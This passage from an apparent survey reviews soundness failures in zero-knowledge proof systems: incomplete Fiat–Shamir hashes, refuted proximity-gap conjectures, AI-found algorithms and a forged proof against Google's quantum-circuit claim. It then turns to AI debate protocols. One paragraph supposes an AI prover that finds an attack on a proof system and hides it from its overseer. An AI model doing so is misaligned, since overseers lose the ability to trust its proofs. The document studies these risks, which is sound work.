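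Following the literature did not always help. The paper that introduced Bulletproofs, a proof system for private payments among other uses, recommended an insecure hash, and the error went uncorrected for more than four years. The paper on PlonK, another popular system, called for hashing the "transcript" without specifying what it included, and several implementations left values out. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) describes a later case at Incognito Chain, a network for confidential transactions, where an attacker could have created tokens and drained users' funds without detection.

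In *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 75 implementations and found 36 such flaws across 12 proof systems. In two blockchain protocols, the flaw would have let an attacker create unlimited currency. Two of the four researchers worked at Trail of Bits, so the count probably includes the Frozen Heart cases.

The mistake also affected a verifier running on Solana, a major blockchain. The verifier is a built-in program that checks proofs for confidential transfers. In April 2025 a security researcher reported that its hash left out some values, although auditors had already reviewed the program. While engineers were distributing the patch, they found a similar gap elsewhere in the code that needed a second patch, according to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*.

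On 10 June, a researcher from zkSecurity reported another omission in the same program. zkSecurity explains that in this type of proof the prover supplies part of the challenge, and the program had not hashed that part. Solana's developers disabled confidential transfers the next day and switched off the whole proof program on 19 June. According to the foundation's report on this second incident, also called *Post Mortem* (2025), nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, and hardly anyone was using the feature.

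Hashing the entire claim is still not enough if the hash omits some of the prover's later messages. In September 2023, Ciobotaru and colleagues found this flaw while auditing a verifier for Linea, a rollup, before its release. The verifier computed its last challenge without hashing two of the prover's messages, which would have let a malicious prover pass off false claims every time. A programmer might easily assume that this challenge needed less care, because the verifier used it only to combine several of its own checks into one. The developers of gnark, a ConsenSys library, fixed the flaw in October 2023. Gnark was also one of the seven libraries in the Frozen Heart disclosure.

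By March 2026 the rule had been public for years, yet the security firm OtterSec had found six more systems that broke it: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that each verifier computed its challenges from a hash that left out values used in its equations. To show how serious the flaw was, OtterSec invited readers to produce an accepted proof of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which has no counterexamples. Each fix took one or two lines of code. Four teams made it within a week of hearing about the flaw, but Expander's team took up to three months and Ceno's about four.

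OtterSec traces the repeated mistakes to how people write this software. Academic papers usually describe and analyse the interactive protocol, where the live exchange fixes the order of events, and leave the hash to the programmer. A zkVM has many modules, and the developer of one may assume that another hashes a particular value. Hashing also takes time, which tempts developers to leave out values that seem harmless. Tests with an honest prover pass even when a value is missing from the hash, just as they passed despite Orchard's missing constraint.

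Trail of Bits suggests publishing test vectors, worked examples with the correct results, because a program that hashes the wrong data would not match them. It doubts that anyone will produce test vectors for every system. Developers can also write the software so that everything the prover sends enters the hash automatically. Binius64 largely followed this design but still failed, because the program's public inputs reached the verifier by a separate route.

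### When the hash covers everything

In the early 2000s, theorists built interactive protocols that are sound with a live verifier but become unsound under Fiat–Shamir with any real hash function. They had designed those protocols to fail, so most programmers ignored these results. In October 2024, the Ethereum Foundation asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review a draft announcement of a bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir when used with Poseidon, a hash function popular in proof systems. Rothblum was startled to learn that the Foundation's cryptographers did not know about the earlier counterexamples.

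*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) gives a counterexample in a standard protocol that nobody had designed to fail. The protocol combines GKR with a cryptographic commitment to the prover's private data. It uses the strong transform, since its hash covers a fingerprint of the circuit, the public input, the claimed output and the commitment. The paper proves that for every hash function and every commitment scheme of the relevant type, there is a circuit, and an output that the circuit can never produce, for which a prover can make the verifier accept with probability 1.

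The theorem applies to any protocol that allows circuits of depth d_c + d_h plus a small constant, where d_c and d_h are the numbers of layers needed to compute the commitment and the hash. Circuits of that depth can compute the hash, so the verifier's next question can become part of the computation being proved. The random oracle model does not capture this danger, because no circuit could contain the oracle's enormous table. A live verifier avoids it, because no circuit can compute a coin toss that has not happened yet. GKR is vulnerable partly because its prover never commits to the values in the middle of the circuit, although avoiding those commitments is otherwise an advantage.

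Khovratovich and colleagues then proved a similar result about ordinary programs. Given almost any circuit and any output a cheat wants from it, they can construct another circuit that computes the same function, along with an accepted proof that it gives the cheat's chosen output. In Quanta's example, the altered circuit is a homework-grading program that still gives every paper the right grade, but a student could use it to "prove" that wrong answers had earned the grade "correct". Running the program on test papers would not reveal the flaw, because soundness now depends on how the circuit is written as well as on what it computes.

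In both theorems, the cheating prover chooses the circuit already knowing the hash function and the exact parameters of the commitment scheme. Cryptographers call soundness against such a prover adaptive soundness. Neither theorem gives a way to forge proofs about an ordinary circuit that an honest developer wrote and everyone agreed on beforehand. Khovratovich and colleagues also describe attacks on fixed, general-purpose circuits that run whatever program the prover supplies as data. These attacks require either an extremely deep circuit or further assumptions about the commitment scheme. Very simple circuits, such as those some systems use for table lookups, seem to be safe.

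*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the result beyond GKR to systems that generate their equations by running a program. A cheat who controls the program's code can break soundness if the conversion into equations is powerful enough. The attack affects variants of Spartan and Aurora, two other proof systems. The paper also proves that computing the first challenge from the finished equations, instead of from the program, fixes this flaw. The system is then as sound as the underlying protocol is when no program generates the equations. The proof does not establish that the protocol itself is sound with a real hash function.

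### Who writes the program

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) finds the 2025 result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. Researchers already knew of strange cases in which the transform fails, and he considers the new ones only slightly less strange and "still highly contrived". He accepts, however, that the result rules out a general proof of the transform's security.

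Green also calls the attack "wildly contrived" but is more worried by it. Developers could avoid the earlier counterexamples by not deploying protocols with obviously suspicious steps. But modern proof systems accept arbitrary programs, so the suspicious step can now be inside a program that somebody else wrote. Green thinks that, at best, users will have to audit each program for one more kind of backdoor, as they should already do for others. It would be worse if an author could hide the backdoor from every auditor.

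Green worries most about recursion, where a single proof can cover thousands of programs by different authors. One malicious program might then undermine the proofs about all the honest ones. He doubts this can happen but knows of no guarantee against it. Recursion also makes auditing harder. A circuit may compute the hash function legitimately, to check another proof, so an auditor cannot reject a circuit just for computing it.

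Other cryptographers who spoke to Quanta Magazine also disagreed. Justin Thaler was more worried in the near term about implementation bugs, and thought developers were unlikely to choose a program with the malicious component because other programs would be more efficient. Canetti pointed out that programmers often modify code to run on different systems, which gives an attacker a chance to insert something malicious. Eylon Yogev believed someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

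An attacker's opportunity depends largely on who writes the program. A rollup whose developers publish one program for everyone to audit gives an attacker little opportunity. A service that proves any program a stranger submits gives more, although a false proof about the stranger's program mainly harms people who rely on that program, unless Green's worst case is possible. So far the evidence supports Thaler's order of priorities. Auditors have found dozens of incomplete hashes in real software, while only researchers have demonstrated the attack on a complete hash. But developers can fix an incomplete hash in a line or two of code, and nobody has a general fix for the attack on a complete one.

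### What developers changed

Before publishing, Khovratovich and colleagues warned Polyhedra, the company that develops Expander, and it quickly released a patch based on their suggestions. Their main suggestion is to ensure that a circuit is too simple to compute the hash, either by limiting the circuit's depth or by making the hash function deeper. They know of no attack on a system with this protection but have not proved it secure. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call such limits highly impractical, because engineers design hash functions to be simple and proof systems to handle complex circuits.

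Arnon and Yogev propose adding a puzzle instead. The prover hashes its claim and first message to obtain the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the claim, message and solution together to obtain the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more computation than the circuit can perform, so the circuit cannot compute the challenge. The verifier only checks the solution, which is quick.

They proved their version sound in a relativized model, where the circuit, prover and verifier can all consult the random oracle. The ordinary transform fails in that model. Their proof covers only three-message protocols, and it does not rule out attacks that exploit the internal structure of a real hash function.

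Polyhedra's patch in early 2025 protected Expander against circuits that compute the hash. That November, OtterSec reported that Expander's hash did not include the public inputs.

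## Security levels that rested on unproved conjectures

A verifier with correct equations and a complete hash still has some chance of accepting a false proof, and its designers have to calculate that chance. Designers of many hash-based proof systems, including many of the zkVMs that prove Ethereum blocks, based the calculation on an unproved conjecture about error-correcting codes. In November 2025, three research groups proved that the strongest versions of the conjecture were false.

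### How an error-correcting code exposes a lie

The prover in a STARK commits to a transcript of the computation, and the verifier reads only a few places in it. The verifier would almost certainly miss a single wrong value among a million, so the prover must first encode the transcript, usually with a Reed–Solomon code. The prover treats k numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at n points, where n is larger than k.

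For example, the numbers 3 and 2 define the line 3 + 2x, whose values at the points 0 to 7 are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17. If the prover changes the 2 to a 4, the list becomes 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 and 31, which differs in every place but the first. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so any two different valid lists differ in at least seven of their eight places.

The rate of a code, written ρ, is k/n, which is 1/4 in this example. Encoding at a rate of 1/2 doubles the length of the data, and encoding at 1/4 quadruples it. A lower rate means more work for the prover but a shorter proof, as Mohnblatt (2025) explains in *Proximity Gaps*.

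A cheating prover can also commit to a list that does not encode anything. The verifier guards against this with a proximity test, which should reject any list that differs from every valid list in more than a fraction δ of its places. The fraction δ is called the proximity parameter.

Testing many lists one by one would make the proof long, so the prover adds them together, using random multipliers from the verifier, and the verifier tests the sum. This is safe only if bad lists rarely add up to a good one. Goyal and Guruswami's *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* describes the property that ensures this, called a proximity gap. Either every possible sum is within δ of a valid list, or most are farther away.

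### How the conjecture halved the number of samples

Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits of security. At 100 bits, an attack takes about as much work as trying 2¹⁰⁰ keys, and each additional bit doubles the work. Provers that compute their own challenges with a hash function can retry in private, so 100 bits of security requires a soundness error of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

In a simplified version of the test, each random sample exposes a far-off list with probability at least δ. The probability that all s samples miss it is at most (1 − δ)ˢ, so a larger δ means fewer samples are needed. The limit on δ is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the code's rate. Coding theorists call this limit capacity. At a rate of 1/2, capacity is 0.5, so if δ reached capacity, each sample would halve the error and 100 samples would give 100 bits of security.

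Mathematicians had proved proximity gaps only up to a smaller value of δ, the Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ. At a rate of ρ = 1/2, this is about 0.293. Each sample then multiplies the error by 0.707 instead of 0.5, so 100 bits of security takes 200 samples.

Many designers assumed that the gap extended to capacity. Because every sample adds data to the proof, this assumption let them use fewer samples and make their proofs about half as long. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) report in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* that several deployed systems operate near capacity, "perhaps too optimistically".

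### Three refutations in a week

The three refutations appeared within a week. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen wrote one, and Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart wrote another. Eli Ben-Sasson, Dan Carmon, Ulrich Haböck, Swastik Kopparty and Shubhangi Saraf wrote the third. Four of these five had also helped propose the original conjecture.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three conjectures behind widely used proximity tests. The first is the original claim that the proximity gap extends to capacity, and the second is a stronger version that the designers of WHIR, a newer test, had proposed. Published results in coding theory already implied that the third, about an earlier test called DEEP-FRI, was false.

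That conjecture concerned list decoding, the problem of finding every valid list within distance δ of a damaged one. If only one valid list is that close, the prover has in effect committed to one set of data. If there are a thousand, the prover succeeds when any of them gives an acceptable answer to the next random question, so its chance of cheating successfully can be up to a thousand times higher.

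Fenzi and Sanso turned this into an attack on a simple protocol they designed to behave like the deployed ones. The attack succeeds more often as the number of nearby valid lists grows. That number can be large in the many systems that encode data with small numbers for speed and draw the verifier's questions from a larger set. Fenzi and Sanso found that such attacks affect parameters in practical use.

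The next table shows the position for a code of rate 1/2 after the refutations. The sample counts come from the simplified formula, except for 103, which the online summary *Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* attributes to Diamond and Gruen.

| Proximity parameter δ | Samples for 100 bits | Status after November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 241 | proved, with at most one valid list close enough |
| just under 0.293 | 200 | proved |
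| about 0.49 | 103 | neither proved nor disproved |
| 0.5 | 100 | excluded |

The exact edge of the excluded range depends on the rate and other factors, including the size of the numbers the code uses. Crites and Stewart proposed new conjectures that stay outside that range, but showed that proving them with a small enough error would solve a similar problem in list decoding. Coding theorists had worked on list decoding long before anyone built a SNARK, so a quick proof seemed unlikely.

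### What it costs to retreat

Mohnblatt estimates that moving a system back to the proved range roughly doubles both the proof length and the verifier's running time. Moving it to the nearest values nobody has disproved increases each by only 2 to 3%. The prover's running time hardly changes in either case, because most of the prover's work depends on the rate.

Designers can also use fewer samples by lowering the rate. At a rate of 1/4, the Johnson radius is 0.5, so 100 samples give 100 bits of proved security, the same number that the disproved conjecture implied at a rate of 1/2. The prover then has to encode and hash a list twice as long.

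A system that takes 100 samples at a rate of 1/2 and makes no other change has only about 50 bits of proved security. Forging its proofs may still take more than 2⁵⁰ steps, because each sample may add more security than mathematicians can prove. The refutations had a smaller effect on the advertised figures. Kadianakis wrote that a system advertised at 100 bits might really have 80, which would reduce the work of an attack by a factor of about a million.

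### The Ethereum Foundation's targets

A forged proof could do far more damage to validators that rely on proofs instead of rerunning transactions than to the users of a single application, because the forger could create coins or rewrite any account. In July 2025, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked zkVM developers to aim for 128 bits of security but said it would accept 100 in the first months of use. It postponed stricter rules about conjectures. After the refutations, it decided to count only proved security.

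The Foundation built a calculator, soundcalc, that estimates a system's security from its parameters and the latest mathematical results. Each team could previously choose its own assumptions. Kadianakis gave teams until the end of February 2026 to add their systems to the calculator. They had until the end of May to reach 100 bits of proved security with final proofs of at most 600 kibibytes (KiB), and until the end of the year to reach 128 bits with at most 300 KiB.

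These targets conflict, since more proved security usually means longer proofs, and long proofs spread slowly across Ethereum's network. Newer tests such as WHIR reduce the conflict. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* cites benchmarks in which WHIR's proofs at 128 bits were about 1.95 times smaller than those of older designs. If that also holds in the proved range, it would offset nearly all of the doubling. CryptoSlate doubted that every major team would meet the targets, and expected the hardest part to be proving that each system's many components were secure together.

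A flaw in the way a zkVM joins its separate proofs can make the whole system unsound even if every part is sound. In February, *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) addressed this problem by asking each team for a description of its design by 1 May, further details by 1 September and an argument for the security of the entire system by 1 December. It also moved the deadline for 128-bit security to early December.

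The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), published in August, explains that nearly all hash-based SNARKs in production aim for 128 bits of security but still need the conjectures to be true to guarantee it. The post doesn't establish whether the zkVM teams met the May target, and it gives no results for individual teams.

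### Attempts to close the gap

The Foundation has also offered a million-dollar Proximity Prize for proving or disproving the remaining conjectures. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) set out the main questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*. In August the Foundation opened a public competition for AI agents on one of these questions. Contestants try to raise the proved security of a particular Reed–Solomon code to 128 bits. Lean verifies each entry, and another program checks that it proves exactly the required statement.

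*The Million-Dollar Window* (2026), an enthusiastic report by the earlier ArkLib campaign on its own work, describes how AI agents worked out the exact limit of δ for several codes and disproved 28 of the campaign's hypotheses. The agents did not settle the range between the Johnson radius and capacity for the codes that real systems use. The campaign also withdrew one result after finding that the files meant to support it were empty.

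Mathematicians have proved that Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen points have good list decoding almost up to capacity. Deployed systems use points that are regularly spaced in a suitable arithmetic, and the ArkLib campaign notes that the proofs do not carry over to those points.

The boundary was still moving in late 2026. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (November 2026) cites work on efficient decoding beyond the Johnson radius and on proximity gaps at capacity. It also cites a paper with counterexamples beyond the Johnson radius in binary arithmetic. Any proof that covers the deployed codes would allow proved security with less than Mohnblatt's doubling.

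### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI systems have also overturned older, more general assumptions about what computers cannot do quickly. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that, on the hardest inputs, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Under this hypothesis, a better algorithm might reduce c from 1 to 0.01, but no algorithm could make the exponent grow more slowly than n.

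In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI independently disproved the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, and Lean has checked the result.

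The discovery removes the basis for many theorems that certain problems must take exponential time, but it does not make any puzzle of practical size easier. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm improves on trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so in practice the algorithm is an exhaustive search.

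### Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves

Some cryptographers soon applied the new counting methods to the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, on which many proof systems depend. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Given a point P and a whole number x, a computer can quickly add P to itself x times. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover x from P and the result, which is believed to be infeasible on a well-chosen curve. For P-256, a widely used curve based on 256-bit numbers, the best general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

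Groth16, Bulletproofs, the usual form of PlonK and the Halo2 system behind Orchard are secure only if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Anyone who could compute them could recover the secret numbers used in the setup of Groth16 or that form of PlonK, and use those numbers to forge proofs.

STARKs avoid this problem. But some developers wrap a STARK in a Groth16 proof to make it shorter, and the result depends on elliptic curves. The Ethereum Foundation's July 2025 rules exclude wrappers that need a trusted setup.

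In late October, Akshima, Eike Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum published an algorithm for computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves based on b-bit prime numbers. Its expected running time is 2 to the power O(b/(log b)^¼), according to kjfriedo's news item on the Czech site Root.cz, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. The O stands for an unspecified constant. In November, a group at Zhejiang University published a version that needs no random choices. Both algorithms build on OpenAI's work on 3-SAT.

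Such a formula need not threaten a real key, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2. For b = 256, log b is 8, whose fourth root is about 1.68, so the new attack takes about 2¹⁵² steps, which is slower than the existing attack. With these values, the new attack would be faster only for numbers longer than 65,536 bits, and a larger constant would make that threshold much higher.

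Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), worked through the Zhejiang algorithm for P-256. Its exhaustive search through combinations would alone take far more computation than the existing attack. Kanno therefore saw no reason to change the 128-bit security estimate, though he did not rule out a faster way to do the counting. According to kjfriedo, neither group gives a concrete figure for the computation needed to attack P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key.

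### A possible practical attack

A separate discovery may be more serious. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", as quoted in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026), but did not publish them. Wang says the affected systems use elliptic curves and notes that the NSA still accepts 384-bit curves as a stopgap. Wang's theory that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 is speculation.

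In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) reports an unconfirmed rumour that an attack on an N-bit curve now takes about 2 to the power N/3 steps instead of N/2. If so, a 256-bit curve would have about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and an attack would need roughly nine trillion times less work. Cook estimates that the energy would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. That is too much for an attack on most individuals, but possibly worth it to forge proofs for a network that holds billions. A 384-bit curve would restore 128 bits of security.

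The rumoured attack would still take exponential time, so it is a smaller theoretical advance than the Bochum algorithm. It would matter far more in practice, because it would work at the key sizes people use. To move a proof system to a larger curve, developers have to replace its parameters and verifiers, and they may have to redesign its circuits.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether AI oversight should rely on such assumptions. They point out that deployed proof systems need assumptions ranging from standard ones about hash functions to bolder ones that designers chose for efficiency, and that AI is now testing these more intensively. Blockchain developers can respond when somebody publishes an attack. An overseer may get no warning, because the prover may be the AI system best able to find an attack, and it has no reason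 to disclose one. Protocols that use no cryptography avoid this danger.

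## A valid proof of the wrong claim: Google's quantum circuit

A proof system can have correct equations, a complete hash and ample security and still lead people to believe something false. In March 2026, Google and its co-authors published a zkVM proof that they had a more efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the circuit. In April, Trail of Bits forged a proof of an even better circuit, and Google's verifier accepted it. Google had the circuits it described, but its proof alone could not establish that.

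### What Google wanted to show

The attacks on elliptic curves in the previous section run on ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms on today's curves using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has such a machine, so people planning to replace the curves need to know how large it would have to be.

A quantum circuit is a list of operations (gates) on quantum bits (qubits). It is unrelated to the circuits that proof systems use. The number of logical (error-corrected) qubits measures how much memory the attack needs. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are much harder to carry out on quantum hardware than most other gates.

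*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quantum computing resources needed to attack the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures. The attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design used about 200 million Toffoli gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Another earlier design used only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Google's team calculated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key, if it had done half the work in advance.

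Researchers had normally published such designs in full. Babbush and Neven (2026) explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google withheld this one to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. But they also thought unsupported estimates could do harm by frightening cryptocurrency holders. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to solve both problems.

### What the proof certified

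The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. Shor's algorithm multiplies points by two 256-bit numbers. Processing these numbers 16 bits at a time takes 32 additions, and known shortcuts remove four of them. Each of the remaining 28 also needs table lookups that use 3 × 2¹⁶ = 196,608 Toffoli gates. If an addition takes 2.7 million gates, the whole attack takes 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million, within the stated 90 million. This calculation was already public, so Google had to prove only the number of gates in an addition.

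Google's team wrote a checking program and ran it on SP1, the zkVM from Succinct. The program does four things:

1. It computes a hash of the hidden circuit, which ties the proof to that circuit.
2. It uses another hash of the circuit to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and counts the qubits and gates.
4. It stops with an error unless all the answers are right and the counts are within the stated limits.

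An ordinary computer can't efficiently simulate every quantum circuit, but Google's circuits use only operations that it can follow.

The tests don't have to show that the circuit is perfect, because a circuit that gets 1% of additions wrong makes the attack fail at most 1% of the time. A circuit with a higher error rate would pass all 9,024 independent tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. As with any Fiat–Shamir challenge, the prover can try again, here by making harmless changes to the circuit to get new test inputs, but with a 1% error rate it would need around 2¹³⁰ attempts to pass.

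Circuits with smaller error rates can pass this way. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes a public contest to design point-addition circuits, which were tested by the same method. The leading circuit in July passed all its official tests but failed on 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs. At that error rate, only about one in 34 million random sets of 9,024 tests would contain no failures. Entrants could search for a favorable set by changing a number that had no effect on what the circuit computed. The circuit's error rate is still well within the 1% limit, but passing every test doesn't mean that the circuit is always right.

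SP1 proves that the program ran as written. It wraps its final STARK in a Groth16 proof, which is needed here because SP1's STARKs are not zero-knowledge and might reveal something about the circuit. Babbush and colleagues point out the irony that a quantum computer of the kind Google describes could forge this proof, because Groth16 relies on elliptic curves.

Anyone who checks the proof learns that somebody had an input that this program accepted. To conclude that an efficient quantum circuit exists, they also need evidence from outside the proof that the program accepts only working quantum circuits and counts their gates correctly.

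### The forged proof

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits looked for an input that would make the program report a false resource count. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* reports two kinds of flaw in the program: memory-safety errors and missing logic checks. Because of these flaws, the program counted none of the nearly six million Toffoli gates in Ryan's circuit. It also accepted operations that no quantum computer could carry out because they were not reversible. The table compares the upper limits in the three proofs.

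| | Google's low-gate circuit | Google's low-qubit circuit | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The forged proof had the same verification key as Google's proofs, which meant it came from the same program. According to Trail of Bits, nobody could have distinguished it cryptographically from the proof of a real improvement. SP1 had worked correctly, because the program had run on Ryan's input and accepted it. The error was in the program itself, whereas Orchard's constraints had allowed a computation that its program ruled out.

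A count of zero would have made specialists suspicious. But Ryan could have produced a proof with any limit he wanted, including one slightly below Google's.

More tests would not have exposed the forgery, because Ryan's circuit added points correctly. Proofs from several zkVMs, the safeguard that Gold proposed for Ethereum, would not have solved the whole problem either, because Google's own program lacked the logic checks, whichever zkVM ran it.

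The amount of computation needed for proving may have contributed to the memory-safety errors. Google's programmers had turned off some of the protections in Rust, the language they used. Trail of Bits presumes they did this to reduce that computation, since a check that runs millions of times adds noticeably to it.

Google corrected the program, and on 15 April Babbush and colleagues submitted a revised paper with new proofs for the same two circuits with the same limits. The paper's figures therefore had not depended on the flaws Ryan found, and Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims are unaffected. Readers still had to trust that the corrected program had no other serious flaws.

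### What readers could not check

If Ryan's circuit had been public, any specialist could have counted its gates and noticed the impossible operations. The proof hid this evidence, and would also have hidden it if Google had made an honest mistake that its program failed to catch.

Open publication lets readers find such mistakes. In *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) thank one reader for finding an error in a proof, which they then replaced, and another for noticing an inconsistency in their Toffoli count. Both readers needed to see the work itself to find these problems.

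Google published its checking program with thorough instructions for using it. Trail of Bits says this was the only reason Ryan could find and demonstrate the flaws. Outsiders could inspect the program but not the quantum circuit it checked, so the mistakes they found were in the program.

On 2 April, before the forgery, the consultant Ivezic (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, called the proof an "arguably stronger form of verification than traditional peer review" for this type of claim. It is stronger in one respect, because a correct program will not misread a circuit or miscount its gates, as a reviewer might. But somebody still has to review the program. Trail of Bits argues that zero-knowledge proofs only shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems.

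### Independent circuits

On 1 June 2026, about two months after Google's announcement, a researcher at the French institute Inria published complete designs and code for circuits that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates (Schrottenloher, 2026, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*). The next table compares his low-qubit circuit with Google's and two later circuits, using figures from his paper and from Long and colleagues. TrailMix is a set of open circuits that Trail of Bits built after the forgery.

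| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit | 1,175 | 2.7 million | no failures in 9,024 |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2.39 million | no failures in 10,000 |
| TrailMix | 1,169 | 2.09 million | no failures in 9,000 |
| Contest circuit with table lookups | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 0.191% failures in 100,000 |

TrailMix solves a slightly easier problem than Google's circuits, in which one of the two points is an ordinary number known in advance. The best contest entries also solved the easier problem, so Long and colleagues adapted one to the form of the attack that Google assumes. The adapted circuit uses fewer qubits and Toffoli gates than either of Google's, even though its figures include the table lookups. But its errors would add up to a failure rate of roughly 5% over 28 additions. Nobody in the contest has yet assembled and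 tested the whole attack.

Schrottenloher's test could also miss errors. To save time, his simulation replaces exact arithmetic circuits, such as adders, with the functions they are supposed to compute. It therefore measures how often his approximations fail but would not detect a wrong gate inside an adder. Ten thousand tests without a failure rule out only error rates above about three in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Because the designs and code are public, other people can test the parts he skipped.

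This shows that circuits needing nearly the same resources as Google's exist, though not that Google had its circuits in March. People who have to replace elliptic curves need to know whether such circuits exist. Ivezic drew a similar conclusion in June, writing in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that the estimates had gone from "claimed but unverifiable" to "confirmed and reproducible".

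Schrottenloher took a central idea from one of the Google team's earlier papers, so his work was not entirely independent of theirs. But he wrote his own circuits and tested them with different software, so the flaws in Google's checking program could not have affected his results, as they could have if he had rerun that program.

The contest also shows how much reviewers gain from seeing the work. Long and colleagues classified 400 accepted changes to the circuits and found that 19 mainly searched for more favorable tests. They could tell these apart from real improvements only because they had the source code. They also retested a sample of the circuits on inputs the contestants had not chosen.

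Replication worked because other specialists could design such circuits themselves. Human replication may not be possible when an AI system's work is beyond every available expert, which is the situation debate is meant for. Another AI system could repeat the work, but its result would be weaker evidence if the two systems tended to make the same mistakes.

### Why the secret did not last

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement at Google, originally intended to publish it. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that quantum computers capable of these attacks will exist within years, and some colleagues worried that the details would help attackers more than defenders. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he calls the zero-knowledge proof a compromise and says the team never expected the secret to survive the year. Four months earlier, they had published the key multiplication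 technique in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, so Schrottenloher only had to make the connection.

Gidney gives three reasons why hiding research behind such proofs is likely to fail. Announcing a secret result draws many more people to the problem, as it did with the contest. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn from the announcement whom to coerce for the details.

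In March, Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to adopt Google's approach. By June, Gidney thought it had negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and concluded, "We should just publish openly."

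## Debate protocols from 2018 to 2026

A debate protocol specifies what each debater may claim, how the opponent may challenge it, and what the judge checks at the end. Theorists have published several since 2018, each with a proof that an honest debater can win. In the first, the honest debater might need more computing power than any machine could have. Later protocols require far less computing power, but they rule out some true arguments or need a large number of human judgments.

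### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information.

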